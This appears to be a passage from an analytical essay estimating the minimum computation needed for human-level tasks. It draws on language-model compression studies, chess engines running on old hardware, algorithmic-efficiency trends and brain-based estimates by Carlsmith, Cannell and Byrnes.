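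Models can also fail to produce facts they have stored. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in a passage like the one where it originally appeared. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% when asked directly. Letting the models write out their thoughts first reduced the failures to 11 or 12%. The models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but found them much harder to recall. Right answers on Li's test are therefore good evidence of what a model has stored, but it may also have stored many of the facts it gets wrong.

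The contrast between facts and reasoning has at least one exception. When *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* compressed the memory used by attention, mathematical reasoning declined more than knowledge did. The paper attributes part of this decline to poorer training data, since mathematics also got worse in a model that had the extra training without the compression. It makes sense that the result would depend on what you compress, because facts are stored mostly in the parameters, while a long calculation relies on the memory of earlier steps.

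Li's most relevant result for the minimum number of operations is that, across mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number of parameters used for each token (it explained 67% of the variation, against 41%). These models therefore do seem to store facts in parameters that they rarely use.

### Small models catching up

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured how fast small models improve. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score, divided by the number the model has. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. According to *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Xiao and colleagues fitted a trend to 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every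 3.3 months.

This trend cannot continue for long. If the size needed to match a 70-billion-parameter model halved every 3.3 months, it would fall to a single parameter in about ten years. The trend may already be too steep. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro. That is a tenfold reduction in three years, while halving every 3.3 months would give a reduction of nearly 2,000 times, to about 36 million parameters. The example doesn't refute the law, because smaller models may also match the old one, but the law requires that a model with only 36 million parameters can match it.

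Even a slower trend undermines any floor calculated from a scaling law, because the law describes models built in one way, and developers keep changing how they build them. With the constants in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, for example, a loss of 3.0 requires at least 380 million parameters, even with unlimited training data. But Xiao and colleagues point out that developers can increase the exponent α through better data, algorithms and architectures. Raising it from 0.4965 to 0.52 while the other constants stay the same would cut the requirement to about 160 million parameters.

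### Seven million parameters

The smallest network with a notable reasoning score is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described in *Less is More* (2025). It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, the network has 7 million parameters and solves 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version. Its predecessor had 27 million parameters and scored 40.3% on the first version, which beat many commercial language models, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026).

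The network starts with a rough answer and a set of working notes, both lists of numbers. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes themselves, then uses the updated notes to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. Every step uses the same 7 million parameters, so a small network can compute for a long time.

This also means its size is a poor guide to how much computation it uses. Suppose each of the 16 cycles passes a grid of 30 by 30 cells through the network 20 times. At two FLOP per parameter per cell, one answer takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP, as much as a language model with a billion parameters uses to write 2,000 tokens. At 4 bits each, the parameters would fit easily into the memory of the 1995 home computer, but the computer would take about 22 hours to produce each answer.

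Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network only on puzzles of this kind, including many rotated and recoloured copies of the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to the test puzzles themselves. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines how the score depends on the network's built-in assumptions, on a label that identifies each puzzle, and on extra computation during the test. The network cannot read text, even a puzzle stated in words. Its size is an upper bound on the size needed to score 45% on this test after such training. The result weakens the claim that abstract puzzles need billions of parameters, but it does not show how small a general reasoner could be.

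### A small core that looks things up

If reasoning compresses well and facts do not, engineers could keep the reasoning in a small model and store most facts outside it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed such a "cognitive core", a model with perhaps a few billion parameters that omits most encyclopaedic knowledge and looks facts up as needed.

This would save a lot of memory, but it might not save many operations. Suppose a core with a billion parameters finds the answer to a question in a 1,000-token article. Reading the article takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters that has memorised the fact uses the same amount to write a ten-token answer. The core uses fewer operations when the task requires a lot of reasoning for each fact it looks up, or when it retrieves a single sentence instead of an article.

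It is also unclear how much knowledge the core could do without. To look something up, it has to detect that a fact is missing and choose roughly the right search terms. A doctor who has never heard of a disease is unlikely to look up its symptoms. Li assumes that a model's parameters can be divided into shares for facts, skills and language, but nobody has shown that these shares can be separated cleanly. *The Cost of Compression* adds that facts in a long prompt compete for the model's attention, and cites tests in which models find them less reliably as the text gets longer and the task more complex.

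The proposal is plausible. GPQA scores for models of a fixed size have risen quickly, which suggests that today's small models are far from the limit.

### When many methods stop at the same point

If quantisation, pruning, distillation and training from scratch all stopped working at about the same model size, that would be evidence of a real limit near that size. Mathematicians similarly take many failed attempts to find a fast algorithm as evidence that none exists. The strength of such evidence depends on how different the attempts are. Nearly all the compressed models here are transformers trained by the same method on similar text, so they could share a weakness that has nothing to do with the task.

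Some evidence suggests that compressed models fail in similar ways, as the title of *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) claims. A shared order of failure shows which abilities are fragile in this family of models, but it does not give a size below which those abilities are impossible. Researchers also disagree about whether compression harms larger models more. Kumar and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training data, rounding harms larger models less, while *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues that compression does more harm as models grow.

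The argument from agreement works best for rare facts, where models from many companies have shown about the same recall per parameter for nearly three years. Theory also supports some limit of that kind, because random facts take up a fixed number of bits. The argument is weaker for reasoning, where anyone who treated the best results of 2023 as close to a minimum would have had to lower that minimum every year since.

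### Matching a benchmark

Another worry is that small models may match larger ones on benchmarks because their developers trained them on similar questions, while falling behind on everything else. Li's results support this, at least for knowledge. A new model that matches an older one ten times its size on MMLU typically scores about 16 points lower on the rare facts. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute level of ability, so their density figures have the same weaknesses as the benchmarks they use.

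Average loss can hide such gaps too. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a rare skill, and compression reduces the probability the model gives to the right token from 0.5 to 0.001. The model has almost lost the skill, but its average loss rises by only 0.0006, far less than the error of about 1% in the best scaling laws. Kumar and colleagues measured only loss, so their effective number of parameters might not reflect this kind of damage.

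A small model therefore gives an upper bound only for the tests it passed. If a model with 7 billion parameters matches an older, larger one on MMLU, then 7 billion parameters are enough for that MMLU score. An upper bound for a person's desk work would require testing the model on the actual letters, accounts and reports, including the unusual ones that come up once a year.

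## How the compute needed for fixed tasks has fallen

Each time a new system reaches an old standard with less computation, it lowers the upper bound on the computation needed. Programmers have been lowering such bounds for decades, and if they were getting close to a minimum, the record might show it. Chess has the best record because Elo ratings put people and programs on the same scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 91%.

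### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2850, in games played at about three minutes per move. Like nearly all chess programs, it looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the positions it reached, and assumed that each side would choose its best move.

A chess program that looks ahead can skip most of the possibilities. If one reply to a move wins the queen for nothing, the move is bad, and the program doesn't need to examine the other replies. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) leads to 810,000 positions. With pruning, a program that always tries the best move first needs to examine only 1,799 of them.

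According to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), Deep Blue's 480 special chips together searched about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Hsu estimates that an ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so a three-minute move took the equivalent of up to 1.4 × 10^15 instructions.

This number depends heavily on what we count. Each chip's circuits worked in parallel, so a chip needed only about ten clock cycles per position, and all the chips together used about 3.6 × 10^11 cycles per move. Deep Blue was also far from the most efficient design possible in 1997. Hsu says that more work on the software could have made it two to four times faster, but the team preferred to improve the machine's chess knowledge.

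Better programs on ordinary processors were enough for a desktop computer to beat the world champion, without the faster chess chip that Hsu thought might make this possible. By 2005 the program Shredder 9, running on a 1,200 MHz home computer, had passed the best human ratings. Such a computer goes through about 2 × 10^11 clock cycles in three minutes.

### Kasparov's level on a home computer

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, would play at Kasparov's rating on a computer running 68 million instructions per second. He based the estimate on games Stockfish 8 played against slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs. A 100 MHz 486 home computer from 1994 runs about 70 million instructions per second. At three minutes per move, Hippke's figure comes to 1.2 × 10^10 instructions per move.

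A year later Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) and published the steps. He started from a rating list on which Stockfish 8 had 3302 points when it searched about 17.5 million positions per move. He then had it play a copy with half as much time, subtracted the difference in rating, and kept halving. These are some of his results:

| Positions searched per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
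|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's rating of 2850 by searching about 83,000 positions per move, roughly 400,000 times fewer than Deep Blue searched. Hippke concludes that it would have reached this level on 1997 hardware, three years later than he first estimated.

But his own speed measurements suggest an earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 runs Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions per second, so it searches 83,000 positions in 13 seconds. Even a 386 from 1989, at 1,000 positions per second, would search 180,000 positions in three minutes, enough for a rating of about 3,000. The 1997 date fits the table only if the computer gets about one second per move.

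A home computer from 1995 could probably have beaten Kasparov if it had run a program from 2016. This estimate combines speeds measured on old computers with playing strength measured on new ones, and does not come from a match on an old machine. In the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2020), a user similarly estimated that Stockfish 11 would have a rating between 2900 and 2950 on a 75 MHz Pentium.

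Memory is unlikely to change the answer much. Stockfish 8 has no neural network to store, and even if the program kept all 83,000 positions at 16 bytes each, they would take up 1.3 megabytes. Extra memory also adds little strength in chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports that tables of perfect play for all positions with up to seven pieces fill 140 terabytes and seem to add about 50 points.

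The ratings are less certain. Rating lists for chess programs are based on games between programs, so 2850 on such a list may not equal 2850 among people. An error of 100 points would change the required computation by about a factor of two. Playing a program against itself also exaggerates rating differences. In the Stockfish team's tests, version 13 came out 631 points above version 3, but the gap is only 379 on a list that includes many other programs. If Hippke's halving experiment had the same bias, the slow versions of Stockfish 8 are stronger than their ratings in the table, and even less computation would be enough.

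### A Raspberry Pi against an old champion

A player who writes as EvilNalu ran a newer version of Stockfish, 17.1, on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer with a processor like that of a cheap phone from about 2010. It searched only 2,200 positions per second, but at the pace of a serious tournament it decisively beat a program that had drawn a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) reproduces the results.

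To get an even match, EvilNalu slowed the processor to 600 MHz, or about 1,600 positions per second, and gave the opponent, now Stockfish 1.0 on a modern desktop computer, 30 times as much time. He rated Stockfish 1.0 at 2850 because it had done slightly better than the program that drew with Kramnik. Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 points out of 100, which corresponds to a rating of about 2750. With twice as much time, it scored 59.5, or about 2900.

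An even score would therefore require searching about 16,000 positions per move, which takes 10 seconds, or 6 × 10^9 clock cycles, at 1,600 positions per second. A hundred games leave an uncertainty of roughly 60 rating points either way, and the opponent's rating is also uncertain. *PAWN* (2026) estimates the original Stockfish's rating at 2747, though not necessarily on such a fast computer. Using that figure would raise the required computation by only about 50%, because doubling the time added about 170 points.

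| Program | Machine | Positions per move | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 480 chess chips | 36 billion | up to 1.4 × 10^15 instructions |
| Shredder 9 (2005) | 1,200 MHz PC | not measured here | 2 × 10^11 cycles |
| Stockfish 8 (2016) | 75 MHz Pentium | 83,000 | 10^9 cycles |
| Stockfish 17.1 (2025) | 600 MHz Raspberry Pi | 16,000 | 6 × 10^9 cycles |

Stockfish 17.1 searches far fewer positions than Stockfish 8 but does more work on each. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network to score positions. The network is designed so that a move changes only a few of its inputs, which lets the program update the first layer without recomputing all of it. This is fast on a modern processor, which handles many small numbers with one instruction. The Raspberry Pi's old processor can't do that nearly as well, and needed about 375,000 cycles per position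 for Stockfish 17.1. The Pentium needs about 12,000 for Stockfish 8.

Yudkowsky thinks a 286 processor could run an AGI written by a superintelligence. EvilNalu guesses that a 286 might search about 100 chess positions per second with Stockfish 17.1 if memory were no obstacle. That is probably too high, because at 375,000 cycles per position a 12 MHz 286 would search only 32 per second. Stockfish's network also would not fit in the 286's memory.

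Deep Blue's success fitted an earlier forecast. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who had built the chess machine Belle, calculated that a program would play at world championship level if it looked 12 or 13 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Deep Blue's ordinary search reached about 12. The forecast was accurate, but a minimum number of positions derived from it would have been far too high. Stockfish, running on the Raspberry Pi at 2,200 positions per second, reached a depth of 20 to 25 by examining only the most promising lines in full.

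### Playing without looking ahead

A neural network can also choose a chess move without any search. In 2024, Google DeepMind built one that scores the position after each legal move, which takes about 427 billion FLOP per move. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games on the website Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, so people make more mistakes.

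Later that year Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, got slightly better results with 33 times less computation, 12.8 billion FLOP. Their network processes the board once and outputs a move directly. It also learns how each square relates to every other, so it can treat the two ends of a diagonal as close for a bishop. In a test on a smaller network, learning these relations improved move prediction by 1.83 percentage points, a slightly larger gain than doubling the network's size would have given.

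At 50 million FLOP/s, the 1995 home computer would need over four minutes per move to run the large network. The small network, which has 6 million parameters, needs 214 million FLOP per move and would take about four seconds. It is about 190 points weaker than DeepMind's network.

These figures all measure the compute needed to run a program, and finding the program took far more. Monroe and Chalmers trained their large network on 500 million games that an older network had played against itself, with about 200 positions per game and 600 evaluations per move, or about 6 × 10^13 evaluations in total. If each evaluation by the older network, which had roughly 100 million parameters, took 5 billion FLOP, producing the games took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken the 1995 computer 190 million years. Training the new network on those games took only about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

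### Recognising pictures

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, OpenAI, 2020) is the best-known record of how the compute needed to train image classifiers has fallen. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 could reach that accuracy with 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

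AlexNet was much worse than people at this task. The usual human standard is a 5.1% error rate, counting an answer as right if the correct label is among five guesses. That figure comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 pictures after practising on the 1,000 categories. A second person did much worse, so 5.1% is a rough figure for a careful and well-practised human.

ResNet-152 beat that standard in 2015, using about 11 billion multiplications per picture, each followed by an addition. EfficientNet-B2 matched the standard in 2019 with about 1 billion. If the additions are counted separately, the upper bound is about 2 × 10^9 FLOP per picture, which would take the 1995 computer 40 seconds. Smaller networks may have reached the standard since. A billion multiplications at 8-bit precision still take about 7.5 × 10^11 gates, over 100,000 times the hypothetical 4n lower bound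 for a photograph.

### Language models

The most cited estimates for language also concern training. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of almost three each year. The uncertainty was wide, with a halving time of anywhere from 5 to 14 months.

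Two analyses from December 2025 used benchmark scores instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and others, put many benchmarks on a common scale. Its estimate of the rate of progress was somewhat higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group that studies how governments could restrict dangerous AI, suggested that the compute needed might be falling by a factor of as much as 60 per year.

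These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how little compute later models need to match the scores of earlier ones. Developers catching up can use distillation, and the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Training after the main run can also raise benchmark scores a lot while hardly improving the prediction of ordinary text. Training on questions similar to the benchmark's may again explain some of the gain.

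The rate also depends on model size. Gundlach and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho et al. The individual improvements they tested by removing them from small models explained a factor of less than 10, and other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than 100. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

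For example, suppose two designs need the same computation for a small model, but each time the new design's computation grows tenfold, the old one's must grow twentyfold to match its performance. After eight such steps the new design is 256 times more efficient, but at the original size it is still no more efficient than the old one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed, so a trend from large models is weak evidence of how quickly the smallest adequate model is shrinking.

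Paul Christiano had raised the same issue for chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). One test measures how little computation a new program needs to beat an old one on the old one's hardware. A second measures how much computation the old program needs to match the new one on modern hardware. In Christiano's invented example, the first test shows a 100-fold gain and the second a 10,000-fold gain. Hippke ran a test of the second kind and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, in fast games. The first test is the relevant one for an upper bound on the computation needed to reach a fixed human level.

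In Keller Jordan's modded-nanoGPT project, amateurs compete publicly to train a small model to a fixed loss, about that of the smallest version of GPT-2, as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. The starting program took 45 minutes in 2024. By early 2025 the record was under three minutes, and the amount of training text had fallen from 10 billion tokens to less than a billion. Records are measured in minutes, so part of the gain comes from using the processors more efficiently, which doesn't reduce the FLOP. The competition also doesn't reward reducing the compute needed to run the trained model.

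### What a plateau would show

If the least computation used for a task were approaching a floor, each year's record would improve on the last by less, and improvement would eventually stop. Chess already somewhat fits this pattern. The number of operations per move used to play at Kasparov's level fell from perhaps 10^15 in 1997 to about 10^9 with Stockfish 8, and Stockfish 17.1 did not lower it further, at least on the processors tested.

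But chess developers have been trying to win competitions, not to lower the compute needed for a given level of play. In the discussion of his 2021 experiment, Hippke explains that they tune their programs for competition games, where the programs search many millions of positions per move. Even the fast games used for testing involve a few million, and he thinks nobody optimises for fewer. At full speed the programs have kept improving. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17.

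One obvious thing to try on slow machines is shrinking Stockfish's neural network to fit the old hardware, as a user in the Pentium thread suggests. In 2024 FIDE, the international chess federation, and Google announced a contest for programs that play well without powerful computers. A few years of serious work of this kind could lower the bound again, and if it didn't, the plateau would be stronger evidence of a real limit. Hippke expects diminishing returns because any program can do only so much on a very slow machine. This is a reasonable guess, but he offers no argument for where the limit is.

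The gains from extra computation also level off in programs that play far above human level, but this doesn't show how much computation is needed to reach human level. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that gained 1,593 points as its search grew from nothing to 100,000 steps per move, but only 137 of them came from the last tenfold increase. Stockfish 8 gains just 14 points from its last doubling.

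At the bottom of Hippke's table, halving Stockfish 8's search from 8,500 positions to 4,300 lowers its rating by 335 points. This steep drop is specific to Stockfish 8, so it doesn't show that no program can play well with so few positions. A user in the Pentium thread puts the first Stockfish version with a neural network at 2400 when it searches only 500 to 1,000 positions, though without giving details of a test. Stockfish 8 needs about 16,000 for that rating. The point where gains from further search level off also depends on the program. Hippke notes that gains fell below 70 points per doubling at about a million positions per move for Stockfish 8, but at about four million for a rival called Houdini 3.

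A plateau would be better evidence of a floor if many different methods had reached it and there were large rewards for lowering it. Even then, it might not be a floor. The fast Fourier transform would be an example if OpenAI's improvement holds up.

A fall in the compute needed for a task can also mislead, because programmers can save computation by dropping abilities that the test doesn't measure. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict which chess move a person will play. Their network with 5 million parameters was right 55.4% of the time, against 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a general language model that they list at 175 billion parameters. The smaller network has 35,000 times fewer parameters, but it can't write a letter or read an invoice. There is good evidence that a 1995 home computer could play chess like Kasparov, but we can infer very little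 from it about whether the same computer could do a day's desk work.

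## What forecasters use in place of a lower bound

To predict when machines will match people, forecasters need a figure for the computation required. No proof provides one, so many base theirs on the brain. The best-known estimates of this kind are Carlsmith's. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, the combined speed of twenty million 1995 home computers, is enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He gives a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

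### Four ways to count a brain

Carlsmith puts most weight on a method that counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where nerve cells signal to each other. Each cell sends an electrical pulse, or spike, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

This assumes that a model of the brain only has to reproduce the signals that cells send to each other. Simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take far more computation, about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s by the neuroscientist Henry Markram's estimate. Nobody has confirmed the assumption on a whole animal, even a tiny one. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm yet behaved like a real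 one in a wide range of situations.

A second method starts from an artificial system that does part of the brain's work. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures per second, which is roughly as fast as people can. Carlsmith's middle guess is that classifying pictures is 1% of what the visual cortex does, and that doing it as well as people do would take 100 times as much computation. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's nerve cells, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, though he calls his guesses "very made-up". Starting from the retina gives 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on which model of the retina you use and whether you scale up by weight, cells or synapses.

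The third method uses a law of physics, Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second, and an ideal computer with the same power supply could do at most that many ordinary FLOP/s. In theory a machine can compute while erasing very few bits, so the brain's work could require more FLOP/s than this, but Carlsmith thinks that unlikely. The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information, but he did not check the estimates based on it.

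None of these methods directly gives the minimum, because the most efficient way of doing a task may resemble neither a brain nor a current AI system. Carlsmith gives detailed probabilities only for one kind of brain model, because probabilities for the minimum would require answering further questions. One of these must be how much less computation the best possible method could use than the brain does, which can't be learned from studying the brain.

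### Has evolution already found the minimum?

Carlsmith's estimates would be close to a lower bound if evolution had already made the brain about as economical as possible. Natural selection would have favored economy, because a brain that did the same work with fewer spikes would need less food. An animal has to feed its brain all day, whether or not it is solving a problem. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that demanding mental tasks use only 5% more energy than rest.

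Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* makes the most detailed case that the brain is close to physical limits. He calculates that sending signals along all the brain's wiring takes at least about 1 watt with any conventional hardware. Multiplying signals at the synapses takes another 0.1 to 1 watt, if the more precise synapses work at about 8 bits. By his figures, the brain uses about 10 watts, which is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

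A graphics processor (GPU) would use far more energy for the same job. The brain's connection strengths take up about 10^15 bits. Fetching them all once from memory chips about 3 centimetres away would take a GPU about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids most of this energy use by storing each connection strength at the synapse that uses it.

These calculations estimate energy per operation, but the minimum for a task also depends on how many operations it takes. Cannell's argument therefore holds only if the brain's methods are also nearly optimal. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the process that optimised the brain's hardware also optimised its wiring and learning rules over the same period.

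His best evidence comes from vision. People take 100 milliseconds to a second to recognise what is in a picture, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred sequential steps. Artificial networks trained on photographs also develop detectors for lines and edges like those in the visual cortex, which suggests that such detectors are a good solution.

But a method with few steps in sequence can still use many operations. A processor can find one fact in the sorted list of 10 million with 24 comparisons in a row. A brain would do better to make all 10 million comparisons at once, because its cells fire at most about 1,000 times per second, while a computer's clock ticks about a million times as fast. Cannell correctly objects that counts like this ignore the time and energy it takes to fetch data from memory, but a minimum number of FLOP ignores them too.

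Evolution also has to work by small changes, each of which leaves a working animal. In vertebrate eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in that layer, which creates a blind spot. In octopus eyes, the fibres run behind the cells and there is no blind spot, but vertebrates have never evolved that arrangement. Evolution may likewise have got stuck on one way of thinking when better ones were possible.

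A reader commenting on *Brain Efficiency* similarly argues that people may be the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, in which case their abilities are weak evidence of what biology could achieve. The reader adds that the mathematician John von Neumann did far more with his brain than most people do, using about the same energy. Cannell replies that he uses "optimal" only for particular measures.

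The argument is weakest for tasks that evolution never selected for. In three minutes, a brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s does 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP. Stockfish 8 needs about 10^9 clock cycles to choose a move at Kasparov's level, over 100 million times fewer. Cannell accepts this kind of example and limits his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing. He says the case that the brain is inefficient is quite strong for newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. He also excludes learned methods, such as ways of doing physics. Desk work such as writing letters, accounts and reports depends heavily on learned methods, so his argument gives no minimum for it even if he is right about vision.

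Some readers doubt the energy calculation itself. A participant in the prize discussion points out that a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules to pass on a spike, which the cell then has to take back up, and that the cell also pumps thousands of ions back through its membrane. The participant questions whether this could be close to the least energy possible. Cannell answers that a synapse reads a stored number, multiplies by it and updates it, and that doing this precisely with noisy particles takes many of them. He accepts that the synapse would be hugely wasteful if it only did the work of a single AND gate. The calculation therefore depends on what a synapse has to compute, and nobody has established that. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* goes further and calls FLOP/s and synaptic operations "fundamentally incomparable".

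### Guesses far below the brain

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them. He offered no calculation to support this. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s, which is about three times the speed of the 1995 home computer and about one six-millionth of 10^15 FLOP/s.

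Yudkowsky similarly guesses that a 1995 computer or a 286 could be enough. He rejects the brain as a guide altogether, arguing in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. This is a good objection to treating the brain's computation as a minimum, but it does not support any particular lower figure, and his own figures are intuitions.

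The 286 looks too slow for at least one human ability, real-time vision. A 12 MHz model processing ten 224-by-224-pixel colour images per second would have eight clock cycles for each colour value, which is too few for even one multiplication. Byrnes adds that a 286 cannot use more than 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that this is too little to hold the knowledge needed for human-level work. Neither point proves that a 286 could not do a task such as answering letters.

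Byrnes gives the most detailed argument for a low figure. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run, at human speed, an AGI as good at science as von Neumann. He assumes that people have had a few years to make the program efficient. He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes, narrows it to between 10^13 and 10^14 per second, and allows one FLOP per spike.

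He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not need to imitate its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is vastly faster than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. Byrnes thinks this might reduce the requirement by a further factor of 100, though he does not justify the number. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, and the card does 8.3 × 10^13.

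Byrnes's estimate of memory starts from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He guesses that it would fit into about 100 gigabytes after compression, and that it holds about 100 times as much knowledge of things like grammar and celebrity gossip as any person, so a person's share would take up about one gigabyte. He also guesses that such knowledge takes up at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. This is about 80 times Landauer's estimate from memory experiments. The card can read 10 gigabytes from its memory 100 times per second, which he thinks is very likely enough for thinking at human speed.

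Byrnes later became less sure of the 10-gigabyte limit, after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He calculated that the books alone might take up 3 gigabytes or substantially more, and said he would be more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, which would not fit in the card's memory. He kept his 75% anyway, because he had already allowed for errors of this kind and most human-level work doesn't require a memory like Peek's.

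### As much as a brain, or more

Other people expect a human-level system to need at least as much computation as a brain. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AGI five years after the first one. In Carlsmith's survey of earlier estimates, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that the brain performs at least 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Participants in a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected emulation to require a level of detail that takes between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, but emulating a brain is harder than matching its performance on tasks.

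Cannell thinks memory will be the main obstacle. He estimates that a single GPU from 2021 does enough arithmetic to run a circuit the size of a brain at the brain's speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Running the circuit would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run about 1,000 copies at once.

Cannell and Byrnes nearly agree on the number of operations, but their figures for memory differ by a factor of about 10,000. Cannell multiplies 2 × 10^14 synapses by 5 bits each and gets 10^15 bits. Byrnes thinks the brain uses about a thousand synapses for every bit it knows, since a fact may play a part in a thousand calculations and each calculation needs its own synapse. For example, many patches of the visual cortex must each learn to detect edges in their own part of the scene, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

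Cannell answers that a compact memory takes more computation to use. This is often true, just as storing results in a table takes more memory but less computation than calculating them each time, but nobody knows how much more computation a compact memory would need here.

The underlying disagreement is about how much of the brain's activity any method would need. If nearly all of it is necessary, the minimum is close to what the brain does. If most of it is needed only because the brain is built from slow, noisy cells that cannot share what they store, the minimum could be thousands or millions of times lower. A human-level AGI running on a gaming PC would prove Byrnes right, but repeated failures to build one could not prove Cannell right.

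### How models choose their low end

Forecasters cannot leave this question open, because their models need a number. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used several estimates in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). The report concerns transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra divided her probability among "anchors", each of which uses biology to estimate how much training compute such a system would need with the methods of 2020.

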